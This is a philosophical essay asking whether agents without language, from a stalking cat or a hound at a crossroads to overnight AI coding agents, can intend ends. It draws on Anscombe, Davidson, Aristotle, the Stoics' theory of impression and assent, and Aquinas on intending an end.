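# Intending an End and Being Moved Toward It: Whether Agents Without Language Can Have Intentions

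## Ends, wants, intentions and dispositions

To intend something is to direct what one does, or will do, to an end. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something, treat intention as the mark of what people do on purpose. But many things move toward an end without anyone supposing that they intend to reach it, and philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about whether animals intend the ends they move toward.

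Here are five cases. An archer shoots an arrow, and it flies to the target. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room drops below 19 degrees and off again when the room is warm. A cat creeps along a hedge toward a bird. A woman walks to a shop for milk. Before going to bed, a developer tells an AI agent (roughly, a program that takes one step after another toward a goal) to add a feature to an app, and finds the work finished in the morning. The last case is already routine for some people. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts a coding agent five times a day. The agent works through eight of Holloran's software projects, builds features he requested the night before, and submits the changes for his review.

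All five move toward something, if "move" can include a change in a room's temperature or in a body of code. Nearly everyone will say that the woman intends what she moves toward and the arrow doesn't. Thomas Aquinas used the arrow as his example of a thing that another moves to its end, because the archer gives it both its direction and its force. If someone shifts the target while the arrow is in the air, the arrow still flies to where the target was.

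A thermostat responds to how far the room is from the set temperature. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) based their account of purpose on this kind of response. They called behaviour teleological, or goal-directed, when the remaining error (the gap between the present state and the goal) controls what the thing does next. Engineers call this negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo uses it, and so does a cat chasing a mouse, but the cat also predicts, running to where the mouse is about to be. They added that some machines can predict in this way too, and that no one had yet found a difference in kind between machines and organisms.

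That account places the thermostat and the cat on one scale. Yet it would be odd to say that a thermostat intends the room to be 19 degrees, so feedback seems insufficient for intention. It may also be unnecessary for having an end. The trio themselves describe a snake's strike at a frog as too fast to be corrected on the way, yet the snake still seems to be after the frog.

The cat is the hard case because we readily describe it as acting for a purpose, yet it cannot tell anyone what it is doing, and nobody has observed a cat deciding in the morning to hunt in the evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example "The cat is stealthily approaching the tree in order to hunt the bird", which sounds natural and uses the same "in order to" that we would use of the woman and the milk. A tradition that goes back to Plato and Aristotle grants that ants and cats act in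 a sense in which a fire burning a log does not, but it reserves a further class of action, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, for human beings, as an exercise of reason. Few philosophers now deny that animals act, but whether their acting amounts to intending is much less settled. Even the stalking cat is a disputed example. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) discusses a passage in which Elizabeth Anscombe would hardly call the cat's movements an expression of intention.

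### Ends, means and wants

An end is what an action is for, and a means is what someone does for the sake of that end. The woman's end is to get milk and her walk is the means, though getting milk may in turn be a means to making pancakes.

A person can want something, expect an action to bring it, and still not have it as their end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action gives an example. Larry goes to Gus the Barber, wanting a haircut and believing he can get one there. He also wants a cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Both wants fit what he does, but if the soda had nothing to do with why he went, only the haircut was his end. The American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that the want a person acts on must also cause the action.

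As Davidson saw, a want and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief have caused the movement that satisfies them, but he did not let go intentionally. A person can therefore be moved toward something by his own desire without intending it, so the line between intending and being moved does not simply separate people from everything else.

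Wanting also differs from intending when nothing goes wrong. To want something is to be drawn to it, whether or not one ever acts on it. Someone can want clean teeth and know that this takes a visit to the dentist, yet spend a year without intending to go. Forming that intention is a change, even if the want is no stronger.

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is disposed to break when struck, and the thermostat is disposed to switch on below 19 degrees. People have thousands of dispositions, such as flinching at a bang or turning left at the usual corner. Dispositions and intentions are hard to tell apart from the outside because they lead to similar behaviour. If the woman intends to buy milk, she will go round a closed road and try a second shop when the first has run out, but a rich enough set of dispositions would produce the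 same detours. Even for people, it is not obvious whether an intention is anything more than such a set.

### Three forms of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for most later work on the subject, introduced intention under three heads, which the milk example illustrates. The first is intention for the future, such as the woman's intention on Sunday evening to buy milk on Monday. The second is intentional action, such as her walking down the street on Monday, which would not be intentional if she were sleepwalking. The third is the aim with which someone acts, such as her further intention of making pancakes as she walks to the shop.

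An intention for the future is easy to mistake for a prediction, because the same words can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives the example "I am going to fail this exam." If a student who says this is asked why and answers that he has failed every other exam in the course, he is giving evidence, and his remark was a prediction. If he answers that he wants to annoy his parents, he is giving a reason that makes failing attractive to him, and his remark expressed an intention.

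A person can intend to do something in the future without having taken any action toward it. A reviewer, for example, may intend to write about a book she has not yet opened. Philosophers call this a pure intention. Pure intentions are a problem for anyone trying to identify intentions from behaviour, because there is no behaviour to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives a more extreme example, a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation.

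The three forms of intention belong together, and Anscombe did not think the word "intention" is ambiguous, as "bank" is. Theories differ over which form explains the others. Most philosophers now start from intending as a state of mind, which can exist before the action and then guide it. Others, following Anscombe, start from action already under way. They hold that someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is in a thin sense on the way there, even if she has taken no step. Their critics point to intentions that are hard to read as actions in progress, such as the intention not to be hit by a car on the walk home.

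If the basic form of intention is a state that comes before action, a creature that never settles anything in advance is a poor candidate for having intentions of any kind. A cat in the middle of stalking its prey is a much better candidate if the basic form is action in progress.

### Aboutness, function and side effects

"Intentionality" is a technical term for aboutness, though its spelling suggests intending. A thought of a piano, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is about a piano. Beliefs, fears, memories and regrets all have intentionality, and so do words and pictures. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it with the image of a mental bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intending is only one of many states with intentionality. A photograph of a dog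 is about a dog but has no intentions. So even if the cat's perception is about the bird, as it very plausibly is, that doesn't show that the cat intends to catch it.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing or hoping, with a content that a sentence or clause can express. "Ava believes that the shop is open" reports an attitude (belief) and a content (that the shop is open). Ava could take a different attitude to the same content, such as hoping that the shop is open. Two contents can differ even when they are about the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for one planet, but Ava may believe that Hesperus is shining and not believe that Phosphorus is, because she doesn't know that they are the same. If a creature has no names for anything, it is harder to say which of several sentences gives the content of its thought, or whether any does.

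Philosophers often list intending among the propositional attitudes, but some dispute this because people intend *to do* things. "I intend to go home" is ordinary English, while "I intend that I go home" sounds like a resolution to go home regularly. Some philosophers conclude that the object of an intention is an action, not a proposition. Their opponents reply that one can always find a clause that fits, such as "that I will get home by going there". The dispute matters for whether animals can have intentions. Anyone who argues that they cannot, because they cannot grasp propositions, must either assume that the objects of intentions are propositions or add a further step to the argument.

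Having a function is also different from having an intention. A clock has a function, which its designer gave it, but as Rosenblueth and his co-authors observed, its movement doesn't work toward any final condition. Biological functions don't need a designer. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart has no intentions. The cat's hunting presumably has the function of keeping cats fed, but this need not be the cat's end, and a cat that has just eaten may still stalk a bird. The coding agent has a designed function too, but that is primarily a fact about its makers, and it leaves open whether the agent has an end of its own.

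Last, people foresee results that they do not intend. Anscombe's example is a man who pumps water into the tank of a house. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* sets out his answers when he is asked why he is moving his arm up and down. He is moving it because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is filling the house's supply. If the water is poisoned and he knows it, but he says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job, then he foresees the poisoning but it serves no end of his. Anscombe held that this answer is not of the kind that marks an action as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention concludes that he does poison the household intentionally, although he does not intend to. They disagree about whether he poisons the household intentionally, but neither holds that the poisoning was his aim.

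Anscombe also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. We can at least ask the pumper, but an observer has to work out from the cat's behaviour alone which results it is after and which merely follow, such as alarming every other bird in the hedge.

### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, that developers train to continue text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of material, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections when it makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises ones they don't. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called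 a "chain of thought", before they answer. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it act: tools such as a web browser, a memory, and a loop in which it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. The user usually states the goal in plain language.

Agents of this kind can work for a long time. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes coding agents that worked for several days without human help, through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, and produced a playable first-person shooter with a storyline. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the leading model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a human engineer roughly 12 hours, a very uncertain estimate. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still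 described fast progress. Running for a long time is poor evidence of intention, since a thermostat can run for thirty years. It is more interesting that an agent divides a goal into parts and changes its approach when one of them fails.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 AI agent products. They counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. They cautioned that they used words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, not to attribute human-like intentionality to the systems. That rule is sensible for a product survey, but it doesn't settle whether some computational processes might amount to intending, just as calling "want" shorthand for events in a brain wouldn't settle whether cats want things.

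### The two questions

Intending an end takes more than being directed or moved toward it, since the arrow is directed at its target without intending to hit it. Correcting for error isn't enough either, if the thermostat has no intentions. The climber's case shows that a matching want and belief can cause the movement that would satisfy them without any intention to make it.

The other question is whether the difference, whatever it is, depends on language. Language might be necessary for having the thoughts that an intention involves, or only for expressing them, or it might just be the evidence people find easiest to use. Arguments against animal intention tend to share a form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action lays out for agency in general: acting requires certain features, animals lack them, so animals do not act. The same two replies are available when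 the argument is about intending. One can deny that intention requires the feature, or investigate whether animals have it.

The cat and the overnight agent are useful cases for testing whether intention depends on language. The cat has appetite and senses but no words. The agent writes all night, including sentences like "next I will fix the failing test", but it is far from clear that it wants anything. If intention depends on language, the agent may be more like the woman with her milk than the cat is, but if it doesn't, the agent's fluent announcements may be very little evidence that it intends anything.

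## Voluntary action and the rational impression in Aristotle and the Stoics

A cat that stalks a bird acts voluntarily, in Aristotle's sense, but does not choose to. The *Nicomachean Ethics* separates voluntary from involuntary actions because people praise and blame one another for voluntary actions but pardon or even pity involuntary ones. An action is involuntary if it is compelled, meaning that the source of the movement lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. Ignorance of the circumstances can also make an action involuntary if the person regrets what he did, as when a man lets off a catapult when he only wants to show how it works, or someone thinks that a pointed spear has a button on it. A voluntary action, then, has its source in the agent, who is aware of the particular circumstances.

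The cat seems to act voluntarily in Aristotle's sense, since its own hunger moves it and it perceives the bird, the hedge and the distance between them. Aristotle also lists the end of an action among the things a person can be ignorant of (a man gives someone a draught to save him, and it kills him), so acting voluntarily already requires some awareness of what one is after. He does not explain there what this awareness consists of in an animal.

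Aristotle takes it as a premise that animals act voluntarily. He uses it to reject the suggestion that whatever we do from anger or appetite is involuntary, since no animal or child would then ever act voluntarily. Paul Carron points out that Aristotle therefore allows us to praise and blame children and animals for what they cause through their own conscious activity.

Choice requires more than voluntary action. Aristotle defines it as deliberate desire for things in our own power, and he denies it to children and animals. On his view, people deliberate about means and never about ends. A doctor assumes that he should heal, looks for what would bring healing about, then for what would bring that about, and stops when he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle compares this to working backwards through a geometrical problem, where the last step in the analysis is the first step in the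 construction. Similarly, a woman who wants pancakes reasons that she needs milk and that the shop at the end of the road sells it, so she puts on her coat.

Aristotle's notion of choice is too narrow to be equated with intention, so denying that animals choose does not show that they have no intentions. He says that what we do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen, yet a woman who grabs a cup as it rolls off the table grabs it intentionally. His incontinent man, who gives in to an appetite he has resolved to resist, also acts without choice, and he surely intends to eat what he is eating. Some human actions therefore fall between the merely voluntary and the chosen, and nothing in these chapters shows that an animal's actions could not fall there too.

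### How an apparent good moves an animal

What sets an animal going, if it doesn't deliberate? Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, names two sources of movement, appetite and mind, and for this purpose he is willing to count imagination as a kind of thinking. By imagination he means roughly the capacity for things to appear to a creature in some way, whether or not they are in front of it. Animals have imagination but no calculation. The object of appetite starts the movement, and this object may be really good or only apparently so. A fox that takes poisoned bait goes after something that looks good to it, and the bait moves it just as well as a real meal would have. (Whether every desire presents its object as good is a question that modern philosophers still dispute.)

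Aristotle gives a short example of the process in *On the Motion of Animals*. In his description, appetite says "I want to drink", sense or imagination or mind says "this is drink", and the creature drinks at once. The passage is as much about what people do without reflection as about animals, and Aristotle remarks that in such cases desire takes the place of inquiry. He then compares animals to automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases the levers and sets the whole figure moving.

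Aristotle uses the speeches to lay out the process, and a thirsty dog need not recite them. It needs only thirst and a perception that picks out the water as the thing to drink. Still, "this is drink" has a subject and a predicate, and one may wonder whether a dog's perception has any such structure.

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of imagination. Perceptual imagination (the translation has "sensitive") belongs to all animals, and Aristotle holds that there is no appetite without some imagination. Even animals whose only sense is touch feel pleasure and pain, and therefore have desires, so he grants them an indefinite imagination to match their indefinite movements. Deliberative imagination belongs only to animals that can calculate. It lets a person measure alternatives by a single standard and combine several images into one. The woman can weigh the near, expensive shop against the far,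 cheap one. When a cat turns from one bird to another, the only explanation available from perceptual imagination is that the second bird came to look more attractive. An observer may find it hard to tell this change from deliberation.

### Impression, assent and impulse

The Stoics said much more about what happens between the appearance and the action. Zeno of Citium founded the school in Athens around 300 BCE, and its third head, Chrysippus, gave its psychology its mature form. Their books are almost entirely lost, so our evidence comes from later writers such as Diogenes Laertius, a biographer of philosophers, and Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who quoted the Stoics to attack them.

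Stoic psychology begins with the impression (*phantasia*), a change in the commanding part of the soul, which the Stoics located in the chest. They compared the senses to the arms of an octopus reaching out from this part. Zeno compared the impression to the mark of a signet ring in wax. Chrysippus found this too literal, since it is hard to say what dent a sound or a colour would make. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind*, he preferred the term "alteration", on the model of air that carries many sounds at once. An impression makes its owner aware of its cause. The other basic power of an animal soul is impulse (*hormē*), the movement of the soul that starts an action, and plants have neither power.

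In an animal, impulse directly follows impression. *The Stoics on Mental Representation* (Caston 2018) translates and discusses the standard examples, which the Christian theologian Origen preserves. A spider has an impression of spinning, the impulse to spin follows in an orderly way, and the spider relies on nothing else. A bee makes its cells in the same way. The spider's impression is of an action, spinning, and not just of an object such as a twig or a fly. Caston takes both impression and impulse to have content that the world can satisfy or frustrate, which would give animals intentionality in the technical sense. The Stoics nevertheless denied that the spider is rational.

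In an adult human being, the impression is rational, and the person must also assent to it, that is, accept it as true, before it can lead to an impulse. She can instead reject it or suspend judgement. Origen says that a rational animal has reason, which judges impressions, accepting some and rejecting others. Epictetus, a Stoic of the Roman period, advised his students to tell an impression to wait a bit and "let me see who you are".

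To explain what we assent to, the Stoics introduced the sayable (*lekton*). In a passage translated in Shogry (2018), *What do our impressions say?*, Sextus reports that they defined a sayable as "what subsists on the basis of a rational impression", and called an impression rational if a statement can set out what appears in it. Diogenes Laertius gives the same account of the sayable. He adds that rational impressions are those of rational animals and are called "thoughts", while the impressions of irrational animals have no special name.

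A sayable is what someone expresses in words, as distinct from the sound of the words or anyone's state of mind. Seneca, another Roman Stoic, gives the example of seeing Cato walking. What he sees is a body, but what he expresses by saying "Cato is walking" is something about a body, and is not itself a body. This made sayables an odd case for the Stoics, who held that only bodies exist and can act on anything, and who said that sayables merely "subsist". Sayables include questions, commands and oaths, but the kind that matters for assent is the assertible, which Diogenes defines as what we say when we make a statement that is true or false.

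The Stoics thought that assent and impulse have slightly different objects. According to a summary that the anthologist Stobaeus preserves, we assent to a complete assertible, but our impulse is toward the predicate in it. If I assent to "it is fitting for me to walk", my impulse is toward walking. This looks like an early answer to the modern puzzle about whether people intend propositions or actions, since the agent assents to a proposition but has an impulse to do something.

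### A dog, a person and a piece of cake

Suppose that a dog and a woman come into a kitchen where someone has left a piece of cake on a low table.

The cake acts on the dog's eyes and nose, and the change travels inward to the commanding part of its soul. The dog then has an impression of the cake, or of eating it, as attractive. An impulse follows, and the dog eats without agreeing to anything. If it had smelled the cat next door more strongly than the cake, it would have gone to the window.

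The cake acts on the woman's senses in the same way, but she receives a rational impression, which she could put into words as "that is a piece of cake, and it would be good to eat it." So far she has only had a thought. She may remember that her son was saving the cake for after school. If she rejects the thought that it would be good to eat, no impulse to eat follows, although the cake still looks as delicious. If she accepts the thought, she has an impulse to eat and reaches for the plate. The Stoics would hold her responsible for eating the cake in a way they would not hold the dog responsible, because her action depended on her assent.

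If the dog is well trained, it may look at the cake, look at its owner and lie down, apparently holding back. The Stoics could answer that the dog also had an impression of the scolding it got last time, and that this second impression brought a stronger impulse. That is a good explanation, but it would also fit the woman if all she did was picture her son's face.

### Why parrots do not speak

The Stoics held that speech can express an impression only in human beings, so they had to explain talking birds. According to Sextus, they accepted that crows, parrots and jays also produce articulate sounds, and said that human beings differ from other animals in having internal speech and impressions that pass from one thing to another and combine them. A person can grasp "if this, then that" and so can take one thing as a sign of another.

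The Stoics accordingly sorted vocal sounds into mere noise, articulate but meaningless sound (their example was the nonsense word *blituri*), and speech, which always means something. A parrot's "Welcome home!" fits awkwardly into this scheme, because the person coming through the door understands it. Assaturian, in *Why Children, Parrots, and Actors Cannot Speak*, argues that the parrot's words are meaningful but still aren't speech, because the parrot isn't welcoming anyone or expressing any other sayable with them.

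Chrysippus put small children in the same position. The Roman scholar Varro reports his view that ravens, crows and children trying out their first words do not speak but only "as if speak", just as an image of a man is not a man. Someone who really speaks knowingly puts each word in its own place and expresses what he has in mind. Another Stoic, Diogenes of Babylon, held that human speech matures at the age of fourteen.

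Even an adult can utter sentences without speaking in this sense. In one edition of a badly damaged papyrus, Chrysippus observes that actors express things but do not swear, command, pray or ask. When Margaret Hamilton delivers the Witch's threats to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, she is not threatening anyone herself. Assaturian explains this by saying that the actor does not independently arrange the words to express a thought of her own. This can't be quite right as a general condition, since a couple who repeat a wedding vow make a promise even though they did not compose the words. What the speaker is using the words to do seems to matter more than who arranged them.

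On the Stoic view, uttering words is not enough, because the words have to express a thought. It isn't necessary either, since internal speech makes no sound. The parrot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Stoics already held that animals have no reason and applied this to the parrot, rather than learning that parrots lack thoughts by listening to them. Varro's remark about putting each word in its place does suggest a test, which is whether the bird can rearrange its words to suit a new situation, but there is no sign in these reports that anyone tried it.

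### How much an impression contains

The definition in Sextus leaves unclear how much of a human impression speech can capture, and scholars disagree. Richard Sorabji holds that the impression supplies only raw sensory material, to which the mind then applies concepts. He cites Diogenes Laertius, who says that the impression comes first and that thought, which is able to speak, then puts it into words. Shogry replies that Diogenes is explaining there why the Stoics teach impressions first, not describing the order of events in a mind. Diogenes also says that an expert and a layman have different impressions of the same picture, and a speaker in one of Cicero's dialogues mentions musicians who recognise the *Antiope* from the first notes of the flute. If impressions were raw, an expert and a layman should have the same impression and differ only in how they interpret it.

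The strongest argument against Sorabji seems to be one that Frede (1987) makes in *Stoics and Skeptics on Clear and Distinct Impressions*. A person could form any number of beliefs from an impression with no concepts in it, so assenting to it would not amount to believing anything in particular. If the woman in the kitchen had an impression only of a brown and cream patch, the impression would not determine what she was assenting to.

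But Frede thinks there is more to an impression than the sentence that expresses it. I can think that this book is green while looking at it, or think the same thing with my eyes shut and my hand on the cover, and these are different impressions. The impressions also differ when one man thinks "I am dying" with dread and another thinks it calmly. Shogry instead explains this difference by adding to the sentence. On this view, the frightened man's impression also contains "and death is a bad thing", which the Stoics considered false. Since they held that an impression is true or false only because its assertible is, the difference must lie in the assertible.

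That works well for dread but less obviously for perceptual skill, such as that of the poultry farmer on Delos who, Cicero says, could tell one egg from another. A very long sentence might capture what the farmer saw, but he may have had no words for it himself. Vanessa de Harven, in Sisko's *Philosophy of Mind in Antiquity* (2019), takes a middle position, on which concepts shape the human impression from the start, so that all seeing is "seeing as", but an expert's impression contains more than any one simple sayable could. Shogry concedes that no surviving source directly settles whether impressions have additional sensory content, so the choice depends on which reading makes the best sense of the rest of the theory.

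The answer affects how far a dog's impressions can resemble ours. If ours contain something besides the sentence, a dog might share that part. If they don't, its impressions must have a different sort of content or none. It is hard to believe they have none, because a dog that received only patches of colour would have no more reason to go for the cake than for a brown cushion. Some scholars have therefore proposed that animal impressions have propositional content that the animal lacks the concepts to grasp. De Harven calls this an unfortunate choice and objects that denying sayables to animals doesn't mean denying them all mental content. Shogry, following Charles Brittain, suggests that an animal's impression can associate one thing with another without making the connection explicit. The dog associates the look of cake with its taste, and that is enough to bring it across the kitchen.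 It is harder to say whether association would be enough for a hound that picks the right path at a crossroads, an example Aquinas later took up.

Children make it difficult to draw a sharp line. Frede explains that the Stoics thought human beings begin life as irrational animals. They acquire simple concepts such as "white" and "sweet" from impressions that involve no concepts, then "horse" and "dog", and eventually the connections between them. On this view, a child's impressions would be only partly expressible for a long stretch of childhood.

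### Whether every action needs assent

The woman who grabs the falling cup doesn't seem to accept any proposition first. The sceptics in Plato's Academy made a similar point when the Stoics charged that someone who suspends judgement about everything could not act. According to Plutarch, the sceptics answered that an impression of something suitable is enough to arouse an impulse, and the impulse is enough for action. On this view, people can act in the way the Stoics said animals do.

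The Stoics could reply that assent takes no time and need not feel like anything. They recognised no irrational part of the adult soul from which a quick action might come, and some of them held that a sufficiently clear impression compels assent. This reply preserves the claim that every human action involves assent, but if assent can be instantaneous, unnoticed and compelled, it is hard to say what the woman has done that the dog has not. De Harven notes that one can state the Stoic position in two ways: animals do not assent, or they do and only human assent is voluntary. On the second version, the difference lies in control over assent, and we learn little from the mere presence of assent.

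Cases of weakness are also awkward for the Stoics. A man on a diet tells himself not to eat the cake and then eats it. Aristotle can say that appetite moved him against his choice. Chrysippus had to say that the man's judgement flipped, as Medea's does in Euripides' play when she wavers over killing her children. It isn't clear what evidence could count against a flip that is fast enough. Chrysippus also compared a person in the grip of passion to someone running downhill who cannot stop at will. This describes some human actions well, but he thereby grants that assent does not always leave us in charge.

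The Stoics treated language and the ability to withhold assent as parts of a single capacity, reason. They argued that to withhold assent is to treat something as possibly false, and that only a claim, the sort of thing one can say, is true or false. The argument seems right as far as it goes. A dog that waits at its bowl until its owner nods has held back from eating, but this doesn't show that it doubted whether eating would be good. Still, a person can have language without being able to withhold assent. Someone with a compulsion to wash his hands can describe exactly what he is doing, and say that it is pointless, and be unable to stop.

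Of the two, the ability to withhold agreement is more likely what the Stoics cared about, because they wanted to explain responsibility, and describing a compulsion fluently doesn't make someone more responsible for it. Intention may require neither ability. A hungry person who sits down to a plate of cake intends to eat it, even if she never considered refusing. A Stoic would insist that she accepted a thought she *could* have refused. But to show that her intention depends on that unused power, we need a reason that doesn't already assume that the dog, which lacks the power, has no intentions.

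## Aquinas on being moved to an end and directing things to it

For the Stoics, the dog in the kitchen differed from the woman because it never assented to anything. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar and theologian, drew the distinction differently. In his view, a creature properly intends an end when it directs something to that end, which requires understanding how one thing leads to another. He devotes a short article of the *Summa Theologiae* to whether animals without reason can intend an end. Like other articles in the work, it opens with objections to his answer and closes with his replies to them.

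### Two senses of "intend"

Aquinas starts from the meaning of the word "intend," which is to tend to something. Both a mover and the thing it moves can do that, as an archer and his arrow both tend to the target. But the arrow tends there only because the archer shot it, so Aquinas concludes that intention belongs first and chiefly to the mover. He also mentions an architect, whose commands move other people toward what he intends, though the masons may not know what the building is for.

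For Aquinas, a thing can intend an end in a weak sense merely because something else moves it toward that end. He says that nature intends ends in this sense because God moves it, and that animals do because natural instinct moves them. In the proper sense, a thing intends an end when it directs its own movement or another's to that end. He holds that only reason can do this and that animals lack reason, so they do not properly intend anything.

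The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the premise that only reason can direct a movement to an end. The best support for this premise is Aquinas's account of what intending adds to wanting. A sick man can simply want health, and he can enjoy it once he has it. To intend health is to want to reach it by means of something else. Aquinas allows that we can intend an end before we have settled on the means, so the man may intend to get well while he is still wondering whether to call a doctor. Once he settles on medicine, wanting the medicine for the sake of health is a single movement of his will, because health is his reason for wanting it. In both cases he has to grasp that he will reach health through something else, and Aquinas counts relating one thing to another as the work of reason.

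The objections start from claims that Aquinas accepts. One is Aristotle's claim that even nature without reason acts for ends. Animals are closer to reason than stones are, the objection goes, so they must intend ends too. Aquinas answers that this uses "intend" in the weak sense. The other claim is that animals enjoy reaching their ends, which suggests that they can also intend them. Aquinas replies that enjoying an end is just resting in it, which doesn't involve relating one thing to another. A dog asleep in the sun, for example, enjoys the warmth without doing anything for the sake of it.

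The remaining objection is that to intend an end is simply to act for it, and animals obviously act for ends, as when they look for food. Aquinas grants that they are after the food but denies that they move as though "they thought that they can gain the end by this movement". He says the animal desires the food by natural instinct, and so it is moved, "as it were, by another". This reply claims both that the animal does not think of its movement as a way to the food and that something other than the animal is, in a manner of speaking, moving it. The first claim is much better than the second.

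### Knowing an end as an end

Aquinas had prepared the claim about knowledge in an earlier article, *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?* There he keeps Aristotle's account of voluntary action but distinguishes two grades of the knowledge of the end it involves. Imperfect knowledge is only apprehending the thing that is the end. Perfect knowledge also includes knowing the thing as an end and knowing how the means relate to it. Animals have only imperfect knowledge. A cat creeping toward a bird may see it far better than we do, but on Aquinas's view the cat lacks the thought that the bird is what its creeping is for.

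Imperfect knowledge still includes more than colours and smells. In *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished?*, Aquinas points out that a sheep doesn't run from a wolf because it dislikes the wolf's colour or shape. It runs because it perceives the wolf as an enemy. A bird, likewise, gathers straw because straw is useful for a nest, and not because straw is pleasant to the senses. The eyes cannot see enmity or usefulness, so he gives animals a further, inner sense that perceives them, the estimative power. (Confusingly, the medieval term for such a feature is also "intention". The wolf's enmity is an "intention" in this sense, which has nothing to do with intending.)

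As Perler explains in *Why is the Sheep Afraid of the Wolf?*, the sheep example comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who held that every sheep fears wolves, even if it has never met one. Avicenna also used the estimative power to explain learning. A dog beaten with a stick perceives harmfulness when it next sees a stick, and it runs away without comparing cases or drawing a conclusion. Duns Scotus, writing a generation or so after Aquinas, did not believe in extra features such as harmfulness. He imagined a miracle that makes a sheep look and sound exactly like a wolf while it stays as gentle as ever. Scotus thought a lamb would flee from this sheep, so the look and sound of a wolf are enough to explain the flight.

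The bird is a harder case for Aquinas than the sheep. Usefulness is a relation between the straw and the nest, so a bird that perceives straw as useful seems already to know how a means relates to an end, which is what imperfect knowledge leaves out. Perler quotes a passage that suggests an answer, in which Aquinas writes that the appetite of the senses inclines to "this useful thing" and not to usefulness itself. So perhaps the bird is drawn to straws that are in fact useful but does not think of them as useful *for* anything. Similarly, a new employee can learn which forms go in the red tray without knowing what happens to them next. The distinction makes sense, but we can't tell from watching a bird carry straw whether it thinks of the straw as useful for building a nest.

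Suppose a dog and a woman come home thirsty from a walk. The dog smells the water in its bowl, perceives it as good to drink, and its desire moves it across the room. The woman wants water too, but she knows that she has come into the kitchen for it and that turning the tap will get her some. She looks for a bottle in the fridge if the tap is dry, and goes without water if she is having an operation that afternoon.

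A dog owner may object that a dog whines over its empty bowl in order to get water. Aquinas can reply, in Avicenna's manner, that the dog has come to associate whining at the bowl with water, and that this association is enough to make it whine when thirsty, even if it doesn't know that whining brings the water. This explanation is possible, but only an experiment could show whether it is true of dogs.

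The woman can go without water because perfect knowledge lets her deliberate. She considers the end and the means, and can then move or not move. The dog, as Aquinas describes it, moves at once. He calls its act imperfectly voluntary, and he says that praise and blame apply only to perfectly voluntary acts. He is stricter than Aristotle, at least if Carron is right that Aristotle allows us to blame animals for what they do. Aquinas seems to think that we can blame only someone who could have considered the matter and held back. On his view, scolding a dog must work as the stick does in Avicenna's example, by making the dog associate the slipper with something unpleasant.

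Aquinas does not count everything people do as perfectly voluntary. In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens this part of the *Summa*, he considers a man who strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else. Aquinas says the stroking has a sort of imagined end, but it is not a properly human action because reason has not set that end. Perler quotes a similar remark about people driven out of their minds by anger or desire. Passion moves them by necessity, as it moves animals.

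### The dog at the crossroads

Some animal behaviour seems too clever for imperfect knowledge. In his discussion of choice, Aquinas describes a hound that follows a stag to a place where the road divides into three. The hound sniffs at one road and then another, finds no scent on either, and takes the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag must have taken the third road because it didn't take either of the others. The example was already old, and philosophers usually call the animal Chrysippus's dog, after the Stoic.

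Aquinas doesn't question the story, but answers that the order in a movement can come from whatever set the thing moving. An arrow flies straight to the target as if it could reason, and a clock keeps time, but the archer and the clockmaker did the reasoning. Natural things are products of God's art in the way that clocks are products of ours. So the hound need not have reasoned, because God gave it a nature that inclines it to act in a rational order. As a sign of this, Aquinas adds that animals of the same nature always act in the same way.

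The comparison with clocks shows that orderly behaviour doesn't prove reasoning, but it doesn't show that the hound hasn't reasoned. Aquinas believes that God made human beings too, and he doesn't conclude that God does our reasoning for us. A designer could make a hound that follows a routine or one that works things out, and we would have to study the hound to know which kind we had.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that animals of one kind all act alike, which is false. A dog may fetch when its littermate won't. De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, a sympathetic study of Aquinas's psychology, gives better examples. Crows and their relatives learn which other birds steal food, and they hide their own food differently when a thief is present. De Haan calls Aquinas's treatment of the hound "far too indeterminate to be adequate". Aquinas denies that animals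 choose because nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing. For him, a sheep that eats one grass and leaves another does not choose, any more than fire chooses to go up. De Haan objects to this reason too, and thinks it is better to say that nature limits an animal to a finite variety of goods in its surroundings.

Even so, De Haan thinks a flexible kind of association still explains such behaviour better than reasoning by elimination does. The anecdote can't settle the matter, since a hound that has found no scent on two roads might run down the last one simply because it is excited and no other road is left.

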